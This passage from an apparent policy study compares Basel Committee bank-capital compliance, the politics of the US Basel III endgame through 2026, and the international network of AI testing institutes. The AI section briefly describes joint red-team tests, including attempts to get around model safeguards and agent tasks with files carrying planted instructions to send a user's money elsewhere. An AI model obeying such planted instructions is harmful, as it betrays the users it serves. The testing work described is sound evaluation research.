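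| Jurisdiction | Date of review | Supervisor and source of the rules | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | October 2012 | Agency with a minister over it | Compliant |
| Singapore | March 2013 | Central bank whose chairman was the finance minister | Compliant |
| Switzerland | June 2013 | Separate agency; the government issued the main rules | Compliant |
| China | September 2013 | Commission under the cabinet | Compliant |
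| Brazil | December 2013 | Central bank without legal autonomy; a council led by the finance minister issued the main rules | Compliant |
| Australia | March 2014 | Separate statutory agency | Compliant |
| Canada | June 2014 | Separate agency that reports through the finance minister | Compliant |
| United States | December 2014 | The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC | Largely compliant |
| European Union | December 2014 | National supervisors; the European Parliament and governments passed the main rules | Materially non-compliant |

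The grades are nearly the reverse of what the shielding explanation predicts. Ministers had clear control over the supervisors in Japan, Singapore, China and Brazil, and all four countries received the top grade. The Fed had much stronger protection, but the American rules received a lower grade.

Nine cases are too few to show that ministerial control helps, though. If the two lower grades had been assigned at random, both would have fallen outside those four countries 28% of the time. The EU is also hard to classify, since its single grade covered nine countries with different kinds of supervisor. The grades apply only to the written rules. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) did not consider how supervisors enforced the rules or whether banks had enough capital. Even Japan's result was incomplete, because the country had not yet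 written its rules on capital buffers, the extra capital that banks build up in good times. The Basel Committee's *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment (Level 2)* (2012) left those rules for a later review.

Eight of the EU's 14 components met the standard in full and four mostly did. The worst grade, "non-compliant", was for the rules on losses that arise when the other party to a derivatives contract becomes less creditworthy, because the EU had exempted certain derivatives from the capital charge. The rules for banks that use their own credit models were "materially non-compliant", partly because EU legislators had cut the capital required for many loans to smaller businesses by about 24%. A €1 million loan that would normally require €80,000 of capital needed only about €61,000. Elected politicians had made these choices to help companies borrow, which is the kind of departure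 the shielding explanation predicts.

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014) rated seven of 13 components of the US rules compliant, four largely compliant and two materially non-compliant. One of the last two was securitisation, the packaging of loans into securities. Congress had contributed to that problem in 2010 by banning regulators from relying on private credit ratings, which the Basel rules used. Many members of Congress blamed those ratings for the 2008 crisis, so this departure from Basel did not come from a wish to be lenient.

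This therefore gives some support to a narrower version of the explanation, in which departures from the standard tend to enter through legislatures. In Switzerland and Brazil, however, politicians issued the main rules and kept to the standard. This may be because a cabinet or a small council can adopt a technical text whole, while a parliament negotiates over each part and gives every affected industry a chance to ask for an exception. Size may also matter. The United States and the EU have the two largest groups of foreign banks wanting access to their markets, so other countries would have much to lose by punishing them, as the theories about power would predict.

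### Later grades

Results since 2014 have not made the pattern clearer. In 2016 South Korea was rated "largely compliant" on capital and Argentina "compliant", according to WatersTechnology's *BCBS Publishes Assessments on Argentina and Korea*. South Korea's financial regulator is a government commission whose chair has ministerial rank. Indonesia's supervisor, which is legally independent, was also rated "largely compliant" on capital that year.

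The first leverage ratio grades came out in October 2026. Switzerland, Australia, Japan and South Korea were "compliant", while Canada and Britain were "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, according to the Swiss news report *Schweiz erfüllt Regulierungsstandards für Bankenmindestkapital vollständig* (cash.ch). The Basel Committee (2025) had already given Britain the second-highest grade for its rules on stable funding and on large loans to a single borrower.

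The Bank of England writes most of these British rules and is well protected from ministers. But independent supervisors can depart from a standard because they prefer their own version. The Bank permanently excludes banks' deposits at the central bank from the leverage calculation, whereas the Basel text allows this only temporarily. To compensate, the Bank sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3.25% instead of 3%. This technical decision may or may not have affected the grade, but other members might count it as a broken commitment.

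Reviews seem to work best on minor departures from the agreed standards. When the Basel Committee examined members' rules on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets a bank keeps for emergencies, it found more than 200 deviations. Countries had corrected the vast majority by the time the Committee's *Review of all members' implementation of the LCR* (2017) appeared. By contrast, EU law still contains the derivatives exemption.

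Officials also react differently to criticism. In 2014 American regulators called their review "substantively both fair and accurate", while European officials disputed theirs, according to American Banker's *US makes progress on Basel III while Europe lags*. In October 2025 the Basel Committee renamed the third grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant" (Basel Committee, 2025). It said this would make the order of the grades clearer, but the new name is also gentler, which matters because embarrassment is the only penalty.

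### Meetings, careers and the secretariat

The Committee normally meets three times a year, and its working groups bring together the specialists who will later write the domestic rules. Officials have a reason to keep their word if they know they will need one another's help, for example when a bank with branches in both countries gets into trouble. Because this applies to both protected and unprotected supervisors, it could explain why the whole system has lasted, but not why some members comply more fully than others.

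Long careers help these relationships to form. Stefan Ingves, governor of Sweden's central bank from 2006 to 2022, chaired the Committee for eight of those years and was one of the main people behind the peer reviews. Wayne Byres ran the Committee's secretariat before he became head of APRA, the Australian supervisor, in 2014. However, a few prominent careers are weak evidence. Officials can also spend decades in supervision without any special protection. In Japan, for example, supervisors are career civil servants who stay when the minister changes.

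The secretariat keeps the records, organises the working groups and supports the Committee between meetings. It belongs to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel owned by central banks, so its budget doesn't depend on any one government. Most of its professional staff are on temporary secondment from member agencies. They take their contacts and knowledge of the standards home, and the office continues after they leave. A new member of the Committee therefore joins a project that already has deadlines, minutes and staff, and stopping it would take deliberate effort.

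None of this can keep a member participating after a serious political break, however well its bank supervisors are protected. Russia last updated the Committee on its progress in September 2021, and its invasion of Ukraine the following February is the most likely reason it has not done so since.

Domestic law probably does the most to preserve an agreement once a country has adopted it. Before adoption, a government can break its commitment by doing nothing. Afterwards, the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. That usually requires a public consultation or a vote, and banks have already raised the capital and rebuilt their computer systems to comply, so a new finance minister with no interest in Basel will generally leave the rule alone. Domestic law also preserves departures from the agreement, such as the EU's cut in capital requirements for small-business loans, which has survived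 several European elections.

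## Political revision of Basel rules in the United States

By early December 2026, nine years after American officials agreed to the last part of Basel III, which they and American bankers call the "endgame", the United States still had not written it into its rules. The Federal Reserve, which is protected from elections, led the work, so the endgame is a hard test of whether such protection keeps a country to an international agreement. In 2023 the Fed proposed a large increase in the capital banks must hold, and in 2026, after a change of president, it proposed a cut.

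### What the endgame changes

Large American banks currently calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with standard weights and once partly with their own models, and must meet whichever requirement is higher. The Basel III endgame limits the use of models because banks' models had given very different results for similar loans. The Basel text still lets a bank model many of its loans, but once the rule is fully in force, the bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives, a minimum called the output floor.

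The endgame also requires capital for operational risk, which means losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. A formula based largely on the bank's income sets the amount. Banks that trade securities would need more capital for extreme market movements and for assets that are hard to sell.

Most of the American figures are percentage changes in the common equity, the best-quality capital, that banks must have. If a bank must have $100 billion, a 16% increase raises the requirement to $116 billion and a 4.8% cut lowers it to $95.2 billion. After a cut, the bank can lend more or pay the difference to its shareholders.

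### The 2023 proposal

On 27 July 2023 the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC proposed Basel III endgame rules for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. The rules would have raised capital requirements by about 16% across the affected banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by 19% for the biggest, according to Banking Dive. Michael Barr, whom President Biden had appointed as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the work. Silicon Valley Bank's failure that March strengthened his case for including mid-sized banks.

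The Fed's governors voted 4–2 to publish the proposal for comment, and the FDIC's board voted 3–2. Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, both Trump appointees, cast the Fed's two dissenting votes. Jerome Powell, then the chair, voted in favour but warned that higher requirements could reduce lending. In January 2024 Bowman told the US Chamber of Commerce that the plan needed "substantive changes", as The Wealth Advisor's *Even some Fed officials are now questioning Fed's new bank capital rules* reported.

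Banks ran television advertisements against the plan, some during football games, and warned that mortgages and business loans would cost more. Housing and civil rights groups also objected, because the proposal gave many mortgages higher risk weights than the Basel text did. Renewable energy developers objected to its treatment of banks' investments in clean energy projects. Some Democrats in Congress took up these complaints. Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, calls the banks' campaign unprecedented and says it won over many lawmakers and divided the regulators. In March 2024 Powell told a House committee that he expected "broad and material changes" to the plan.

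### Barr's softer version and his resignation

Barr outlined those changes in September 2024. The new version would have raised capital requirements for the eight largest banks by about 9%. It lowered the proposed risk weights for mortgages and exempted banks with less than $250 billion of assets from most of the plan. The agencies never formally published it. It reportedly lacked a majority on the FDIC's board, and in November Trump won the presidential election.

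Barr told Congress that month that he planned to serve out his term as vice chair, which ran until July 2026. Trump's advisers were reportedly discussing whether the president could demote him, a question the law doesn't address. On 6 January 2025 Barr announced he would give up the title at the end of February, because a dispute over it could distract the Fed. The Fed said it would not take up major new rules until he had a successor.

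Barr stayed on as a governor, leaving no vacancy on the board, so Trump had to choose the new head of supervision from the sitting governors. He nominated Bowman in March, and the Senate confirmed her in June by 48 votes to 46.

### The 2026 proposal

On 19 March 2026 the three agencies published a new plan. The Fed approved it 6–1, with Barr voting against, and the FDIC's board approved it unanimously, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The FDIC's board had no Democratic members by then.

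The headline figure for the largest banks, a cut of 4.8%, combines several rules:

| Rule | Change in required common equity, largest banks |
|---|---|
| Basel endgame | +1.4% |
| Surcharge on the eight most important banks | −3.8% |
| These two together | −2.4% |
| With changes to the Fed's annual stress test | −4.8% |

Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* points out that the endgame itself would still raise capital requirements slightly. Much of the reduction comes from the surcharge, an extra requirement for banks whose failure would do the most damage. The American formula is stricter than the Basel one, and *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported in December that six American banks faced higher surcharges at home than under Basel. The United States can cut these surcharges without breaking its Basel commitment, as long as they stay above the international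 level.

Dollar estimates vary because they cover different rules and banks. In a joint letter, banking groups estimated the reduction in required capital for the eight largest banks at about $22 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Banks to make final push on capital rule changes*. Barr's figure for the same banks is $60 billion, but it includes a looser leverage requirement that the agencies had already finalized in 2025, and it covers tier 1 capital, a slightly broader category than common equity. Fed staff estimated the reduction for the whole banking system, including the leverage change, at about $117 billion, or a little under 6% of its tier 1 capital.

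The Fed finalized the stress-test changes on 30 September 2026 by another 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The endgame and surcharge rules were still unfinished in early December. Bowman told a House committee on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish them shortly. *Lazít a Fed* (Portfolio.hu, 2026), a Hungarian report on her testimony, says she expected this before the end of the year, while EconoTimes says the Fed gave no specific date.

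### How close the plan is to the Basel text

Fed staff told the governors that the plan was broadly consistent with Basel and stricter overall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026). It is stricter mainly because it bans banks from using their own models for credit risk, which Basel still allows for many loans. Vice Chair Bowman calls this ban the plan's biggest departure from the standard in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) and notes that it leaves American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign competitors.

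Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, counts more than 20 significant departures in the other direction and objects particularly to the treatment of trading. Suppose a bank's only business is trading, and its capital requirement is $100 million under the standard method but $50 million under the bank's own model. Basel's output floor would raise the requirement to $72.5 million. The American plan has no such floor, so the bank would need only $50 million. If the model gave $120 million instead, the bank would need only $100 million, because the plan caps the requirement at the standard result.

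The United States could end up requiring more total capital than Basel does even if its trading rules are too lenient, because stricter rules on loans can outweigh them. But the Basel Committee's reviewers don't normally let extra strictness in one part of a country's rules make up for a gap in another, so the United States could still get a poor grade for its trading rules.

Bowman thinks the comparison matters less than whether a rule is reasonable for American banks. She added that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it. The Committee makes no such demand, so the threat was mild, but Bowman leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, one of the Committee's most powerful members. In October she urged international regulators to drop "less valuable work" (Jarvis, 2026, *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Must Focus On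 Material Risks*).

### How politics reached the Federal Reserve

Trump could change the board's policy without a majority on it, because by law the vice chair for supervision develops the board's proposals on bank regulation and the governors vote on those proposals. One appointment therefore changed what the board was considering, even though most of its members stayed the same. Powell, Philip Jefferson and Lisa Cook had voted to publish the 2023 plan, and they voted to publish the 2026 plan too, although together with Barr they could have blocked it by four votes to three. Jefferson and Cook said they would judge the final rules on their merits, so their votes didn't commit them to the cut.

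The threat to Barr's title as the Fed's vice chair for supervision led him to give it up about 17 months early, and it is unclear whether the Supreme Court's later ruling for Cook would have protected it. In February 2025 the president also gained a more direct way to influence bank rules, through an executive order that requires the Fed to send important drafts to the White House.

Congress never voted on the endgame. It influenced the outcome through hearings and letters, and because Powell wanted broad support before going ahead. Banking Dive credits Republicans with defeating both the 2023 plan and the 2024 version. Republicans could not have done this alone, because they controlled only the House and had a minority of the votes at both the Fed and the FDIC. The plan also lost support among Democrats and among centrists on the Fed's board.

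Lobbying continued under Bowman, but by then the banks wanted adjustments rather than a new plan. In June 2026 they asked the agencies to drop a proposed capital requirement for unused credit card limits. Banks need no capital for these limits today because they can cancel them at any time. The proposal would count 10% of the unused amount as if the bank had lent it, since a bank may not want to cut off its customers in a crisis. By December bank executives no longer expected major changes, according to Portfolio.hu.

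Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued the Fed and Bowman in September, alleging that she broke the law on rulemaking by discussing the plan privately with banks. The complaint cites a Bloomberg report that she told Wall Street leaders to support the plan and stop asking for exceptions (Price and Schroeder, 2026, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). The suit may be hard to win, because courts have generally allowed officials to meet interested parties while writing ordinary rules. In November the Fed asked the judge to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules were not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

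The banks had more success with a lawsuit, although they did not win a judgment. In December 2024 their trade groups sued the Fed over the secrecy of its stress tests. The Fed later agreed to seek comments each year on its models and scenarios, and to average each bank's results over two years. The groups dropped the case on 3 December 2026 (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The change of leadership probably mattered more, but the suit gave the Fed another reason to move toward what the banks wanted.

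### Correction and partisan revision

Some revision of the 2023 plan was justified whoever won the election. In 2016 the governors who oversee the Basel Committee had said that the last reforms should not significantly raise capital requirements overall, and the plan's 16% increase was hard to reconcile with that. The American agencies began collecting detailed data on the plan's effects only after publishing it. The plan also required banks to hold capital against operational and trading losses that the Fed's stress test already covered in part. Waller had raised concerns about this overlap.

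The timing helps separate the two kinds of change. For the largest banks, the planned increase in capital requirements fell from 19% to 9% while Democrats still led all three agencies. After the change of president, it became a cut of 2.4%, or 4.8% with the stress test included. A little less than half of the movement therefore came before the election, though this split is approximate because the figures don't cover exactly the same rules. The earlier reduction was not purely correction either, since Barr was responding to both good criticism and heavy lobbying, often on the same points.

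Agreement across party lines is a better guide to which changes would last. Barr opposed the 2026 plan but supported several parts of it, and those parts would probably have survived under either party. He agreed that the surcharge should depend on a bank's average position over the year, because banks can shrink for a few days in December to lower a year-end figure. He also supported making more large banks count unrealised losses on some of their bonds. Silicon Valley Bank's failure had exposed the weakness of leaving those losses out.

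The surcharge's treatment of short-term funding is more contentious. Banks that borrow from other financial firms for days or weeks can lose the money quickly in a panic, so this borrowing raises their surcharge. When the Fed designed the formula in 2015, it intended short-term funding to make up 20% of a bank's score, but in practice it has made up about 30%. The 2026 plan would bring it back to 20%. Barr disagrees, arguing that if banks rely on this funding more than the Fed expected, the danger is greater and the higher share is right. He notes that the funding grew from about 30% to 40% of their risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. Staff replied that it had stayed at around 20% of their total assets. Officials could disagree about this in good faith, and data alone won't settle it, but the side whose party had won the election prevailed.

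The size of the cut is the subject of a similar dispute. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), Bowman said the Fed had examined each rule separately and had not started from a target. Staff repeated this at the March meeting. They also told the governors that they had compared the result with 2019 and found that the plan mostly reversed the increases since then. Stephen Miran, a governor appointed by Trump in 2025, called the 2019 level a benchmark and asked how the Fed might go below it. Cook, a Biden appointee, agreed that the surcharge formula needed updating for economic growth, but she preferred to measure each bank against the financial system as a whole, partly because this would prevent accusations of "reverse engineering".

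Staff expected the plan to raise the risk of bank failures by an "immaterial" amount. *Courting Crisis*, a post by Kress and the economists who run the Money and Banking website, argues that it would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks. Barr warns that the Fed has also cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, so fewer examiners would be watching banks with less capital.

The final rules may also face a legal challenge. The Collins Amendment, a 2010 law, bars regulators from setting capital requirements for large banks below the generally applicable ones. Barr argues that keeping two calculations for the largest banks ensures compliance, but the plan would leave only one. *Feds' Capital Revamp Has A Dodd-Frank Problem, Critics Say* (Hill, 2026) reports that critics complained the agencies had "astoundingly" ignored the problem.

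### Delays in Britain and the EU

Foreign supervisors reacted before the United States had changed any rule. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had planned to introduce its version of the Basel rules in January 2026. On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, it postponed the start to January 2027 and said it wanted more clarity about American plans. In July 2025 it proposed delaying the rules on banks' own models of trading risk until January 2028.

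The PRA's legal independence did not remove the problem of foreign competition. The PRA expected its rules to raise British banks' requirements by less than 1% overall, so the delay spared them little in total. But the effects are larger in trading, where some British banks compete with American ones. Since 2023 the law has also required the PRA to consider Britain's competitiveness and growth, as long as this doesn't conflict with keeping banks safe. The PRA consulted the Treasury about the delay while the government was pressing regulators to support growth.

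The EU began applying most of the endgame rules in January 2025, before it was clear what the United States would do. The European Commission postponed the trading rules, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027, both times citing the need for fair competition with banks in other countries, especially the United States. These delays used up the two years that EU law allowed.

These delays result from American hesitation, and the Fed's own figures leave them out. Each government can reasonably say that it is waiting for the others. Barr fears that if the final American rules drop the floor for trading risk, other countries may drop theirs, in a "race to the bottom". Britain and the EU have so far delayed rules rather than abandoned them, but their banks will have a strong argument for further concessions if Washington adopts the March plan unchanged.

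### The Fed's exit from the climate network

On the same day as the British delay, the Fed left the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS). Eight central banks and supervisors had founded this voluntary group in 2017 to share methods for measuring the financial risks of climate change, and by 2025 it had more than 140 members. The NGFS publishes scenarios, such as how a sudden carbon tax might affect banks' loans, but its members don't have to use them.

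The Fed said it left the network because the network's work had spread to subjects outside the Fed's legal mandate. Powell later denied that politics had driven the decision. He had said since at least 2023 that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker", which is consistent with the Fed's explanation. The timing still suggests that the election mattered. Republicans in Congress had long criticised the Fed's membership, and the Fed left in the last days before they took control of the whole government. It had joined in December 2020, a few weeks after Biden's victory, though it had taken part in the network's discussions for more than a year before joining.

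New appointees do not explain the Fed's exit from the network. Powell was chair both when it joined and when it left, and in January 2025 Biden appointees held four of the board's seven seats. Trump also did not yet have the power to give instructions. If the election influenced the governors, they were anticipating a conflict, and perhaps gave up something less important to protect their control of interest rates. The OCC, which is part of the Treasury and less independent than the Fed, left later, in February, after the new administration had replaced its head.

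Leaving also had few consequences for the Fed, since other central banks could not punish it and American banks lost no business. The United States benefits more from belonging to the Basel Committee. At the March 2026 meeting, Cook said that continued American leadership in such bodies helped American banks compete on equal terms. Barr pointed out that foreign regulators need to believe that American banks are subject to strong enough standards.

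### What the governors' protection achieved

Job security prevented a quick change of personnel at the Fed. The FDIC's chair left the day before Trump's inauguration and a Republican took over at once, but Barr kept his seat and his vote at the Fed. He could tell the public exactly which international standards the 2026 plan would weaken. A dismissed official would have had less access to the staff's analysis and could not have formally dissented.

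Protection probably also slowed the revision. The new plan came out 14 months after the inauguration, partly because the Fed waited for a new vice chair. But slow procedure had already hurt the stricter plan, because the three agencies spent more than a year after July 2023 consulting and negotiating, and the election came before they agreed on a final text. Rules that force regulators to consult and persuade one another favour whoever is content with the existing requirements, which in 2023 and 2024 was the banks.

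Even if the agencies had finished Barr's 9% version in late 2024, Congress might still have cancelled it, despite the governors' independence. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules from roughly the last five months of the previous session by simple majorities, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate. In 2025 Republicans used this power against an OCC rule on bank mergers. To avoid that risk, the agencies would have had to complete the endgame by about the end of July 2024, a year after they proposed it.

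## The international network of AI institutes after the 2025 change in US policy

The ten members of the international network of AI institutes are much less protected from elections than the Fed's governors. None has left the network since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, partly because membership requires little.

### What the founders promised

Governments endorsed the idea of a network in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) expresses a "shared ambition" to develop one. Its signatories intend to "take steps" towards a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include" sharing information about AI models "as appropriate", monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging tests. The statement sets no deadlines. A UK government press release used firmer language, saying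 the agreement had "committed nations to work together" to launch the network. Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May and lost it, so a Labour government represented Britain at the launch.

Ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul. The network started without two of them, Germany and Italy, but included Kenya, which had not signed, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

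The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the American institute became its first chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The members chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, they still had to discuss how to govern the network and how often to meet.

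The launch came with pledges of more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound. Governments and charities each promised to fund their own projects rather than contribute to a common budget. The largest contribution for the first year, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in July 2025. It is unclear how much of that money USAID had spent by then.

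The Seoul statement and the launch documents did not create a secretariat like the Basel Committee's or set any standard that a member could fail to meet, so the only way to judge the network's durability is by which activities its members have continued.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Ten | The same ten | The same ten |
| Meetings | San Francisco | Paris, Vancouver, San Diego | Seoul; another planned in India |
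| Leadership | United States, as chair | Britain, as coordinator, from December | Britain, as coordinator |
| Joint tests | One; the United States helped lead it | Two; the United States took part in neither | None announced |
| American role in meetings | Host | Host in San Diego | Listed as a member |
| Main subjects | Synthetic content, model testing, risk assessment | Model testing | Methods for automated testing |

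The network's membership has been stable but has not grown. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network's launch, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. None of the four is on the network's July 2026 membership list. The Basel Committee, by contrast, admitted China, Brazil and several other large economies in 2009.

The Seoul meeting in July 2026 appears to be the most recent. Attendance is harder to track than membership because the official accounts of the meetings don't list participants. A government could therefore remain a member while sending a junior official, or nobody. Each Basel member, by contrast, has to send someone senior enough to commit the institution.

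### The joint tests

An institute can rely on a foreign institute's result only if both would give the same model about the same score. The network's members have run three joint tests to find out what makes their scores differ.

In the first exercise, held before the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent claims when it should rely only on a text it was given. Small differences in how they ran the tests could change the results.

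Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which they published in February 2025. It covered ten languages and two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, according to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* describes how the testers asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, among other things, and tried to get around the models' safeguards. They had trouble with imperfect translations, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether an answer was safe.

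The Australian government page *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names nine participants in the international test, and the United States is not among them. This is weak evidence of a change in American policy, because the results came out three weeks after Trump's inauguration and the members had probably divided up the work while Biden was still president.

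The American absence from the third test is more significant, because the network published it in July 2025, six months into the new administration. The same nine members took part, and the published accounts include no explanation for the American absence. It may have been a political decision, but the American institute had also just changed its name and had no permanent director.

The third test examined agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one half of it, on fraud and leaks of private information. The agents worked in nine languages with simulated tools, on three kinds of task:

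- openly malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport;
- harmless requests where a file contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else;
- harmless requests that were easy to handle badly, such as sending information to a person when two contacts had the same name.

An agent passed the last kind if it asked which contact the user meant. It failed if it did something harmful or refused a harmless task.

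The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier test of ordinary conversation, the best rate was about 99%. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* acknowledges that the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but agents may well be harder to make safe than chatbots. The testers also had two other models grade the agents. These disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

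Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave agents hacking exercises and changed the settings to see which ones affected the results. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

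In the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that they were mainly interested in testing methods rather than in how the models performed. They identify the models only as "Model A", "Model B" and so on. The institutes therefore learned a good deal about testing agents, but a hospital or bank choosing a product could not have used the exercise to avoid the weaker model.

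### A new name and a narrower subject

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The following week Britain announced that the group had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Both founding institutes had already dropped the word from their names, although several other members, including those in Canada and Singapore, have kept it.

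The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also announces Britain as the network's coordinator. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, emphasised public trust, which the government considers vital to AI adoption.

CAISI, as the US institute was then called, hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) has a different emphasis, and says CAISI's aims in the network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". At the launch in 2024, Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned against advancing AI as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences", TIME reported.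 NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network, although the institute had a different name then and Biden was president, so the new administration apparently preferred to take credit for the network rather than leave it.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, give estimates of uncertainty and consider how a model performs in different languages. They had not settled how much testers should publish when the details could help someone misuse a model. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that the network would meet again at that month's AI summit in India.

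The network published its first detailed guidance in July, when its members met in Seoul alongside another research conference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a practical manual that shows private companies and other outside testers how to choose an existing test, get a model to perform at its best and find faults in the testing software. It also advises testers who use a model as a grader to compare a sample of its grades with human grades, which is sensible given the disagreements in the 2025 test. The manual builds on draft guidance from NIST, so the United States has influenced the network's written work even though it missed two of the three joint tests.

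The manual does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. An institute worried about biological weapons or loss of control would need most of these. The manual also leaves out how to interpret results, which was part of one of the network's four areas of work in 2024. The members' next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

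### The British–American partnership

The British and American institutes do their most sensitive joint work outside the network. On 1 April 2024, seven weeks before the Seoul statement, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. It was not legally binding but was more specific than the Seoul text. Under it, the institutes would carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff.

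In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They found that users could get around its safeguards and obtain answers the model should have refused, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. None of the network's three tests appears to have involved an unreleased model.

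Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, who signed the memorandum, had both left office by the end of January 2025, but the partnership continued. That September, the Starmer and Trump governments signed a broader technology agreement under which the two institutes would work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. Three months later, news organisations reported that the US government had paused work on the agreement because of unrelated trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital services. The institutes kept working together, and in July 2026 they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

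Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA in 2026 that the partnership with the US government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced another AI partnership with the United States on 22 September, to protect critical infrastructure. Two days later Politico revealed that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, which showed that Bradley had been too optimistic about access to them.

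The partnership is much more useful to Britain than the network is, but it also gives Washington more to withhold. A disagreement between the two governments can suddenly stop the testing of unreleased models. The network is less exposed to this risk because its members mostly share methods, and they test models they can get without a government's permission.

### Survival or an empty name

On a favourable reading, the network survived because it narrowed its scope. Choosing a common way to test models is mostly a coordination problem, which Verdier thought networks of regulators could solve. American companies benefit if a test in Tokyo gives the same result as one in Washington, so an administration that opposes foreign regulation can still support the work. The United States hosted the San Diego meeting only 11 months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which fits this reading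 well.

On a critical reading, the network survived but lost its purpose. The Seoul signatories talked about sharing information on models' risks and monitoring incidents, but the network's 2026 publications do neither. Two of the three San Francisco priorities, synthetic content and risk assessment, have almost vanished from its public work. Governments also dropped a more demanding promise. In Seoul they had agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks" from AI and confirm them at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations, but the summit ended without any.

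This reading is right about the plans but exaggerates what the network was doing before 2025. The network's one joint test under Biden covered a public model's academic knowledge and language skills, and was already mainly about testing methods. The network had not published a warning about a particular model or set up a system for reporting incidents, so it had little safety work to lose. The change in US policy probably ended the prospect of a more ambitious network but left the existing work largely intact.

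Protection from political control also doesn't explain why members stayed in the network. In 2025 the presidency passed to the opposing party in both the United States and South Korea. Both countries' institutes stayed, even though neither had much protection from the new government. The Federal Reserve, which had far more protection, left its climate network in January 2025. But staying in the AI network required almost nothing of these governments, so we can infer little from it about whether their institutes would keep a promise that hurt a domestic company.

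### Burnham's plan for the G20

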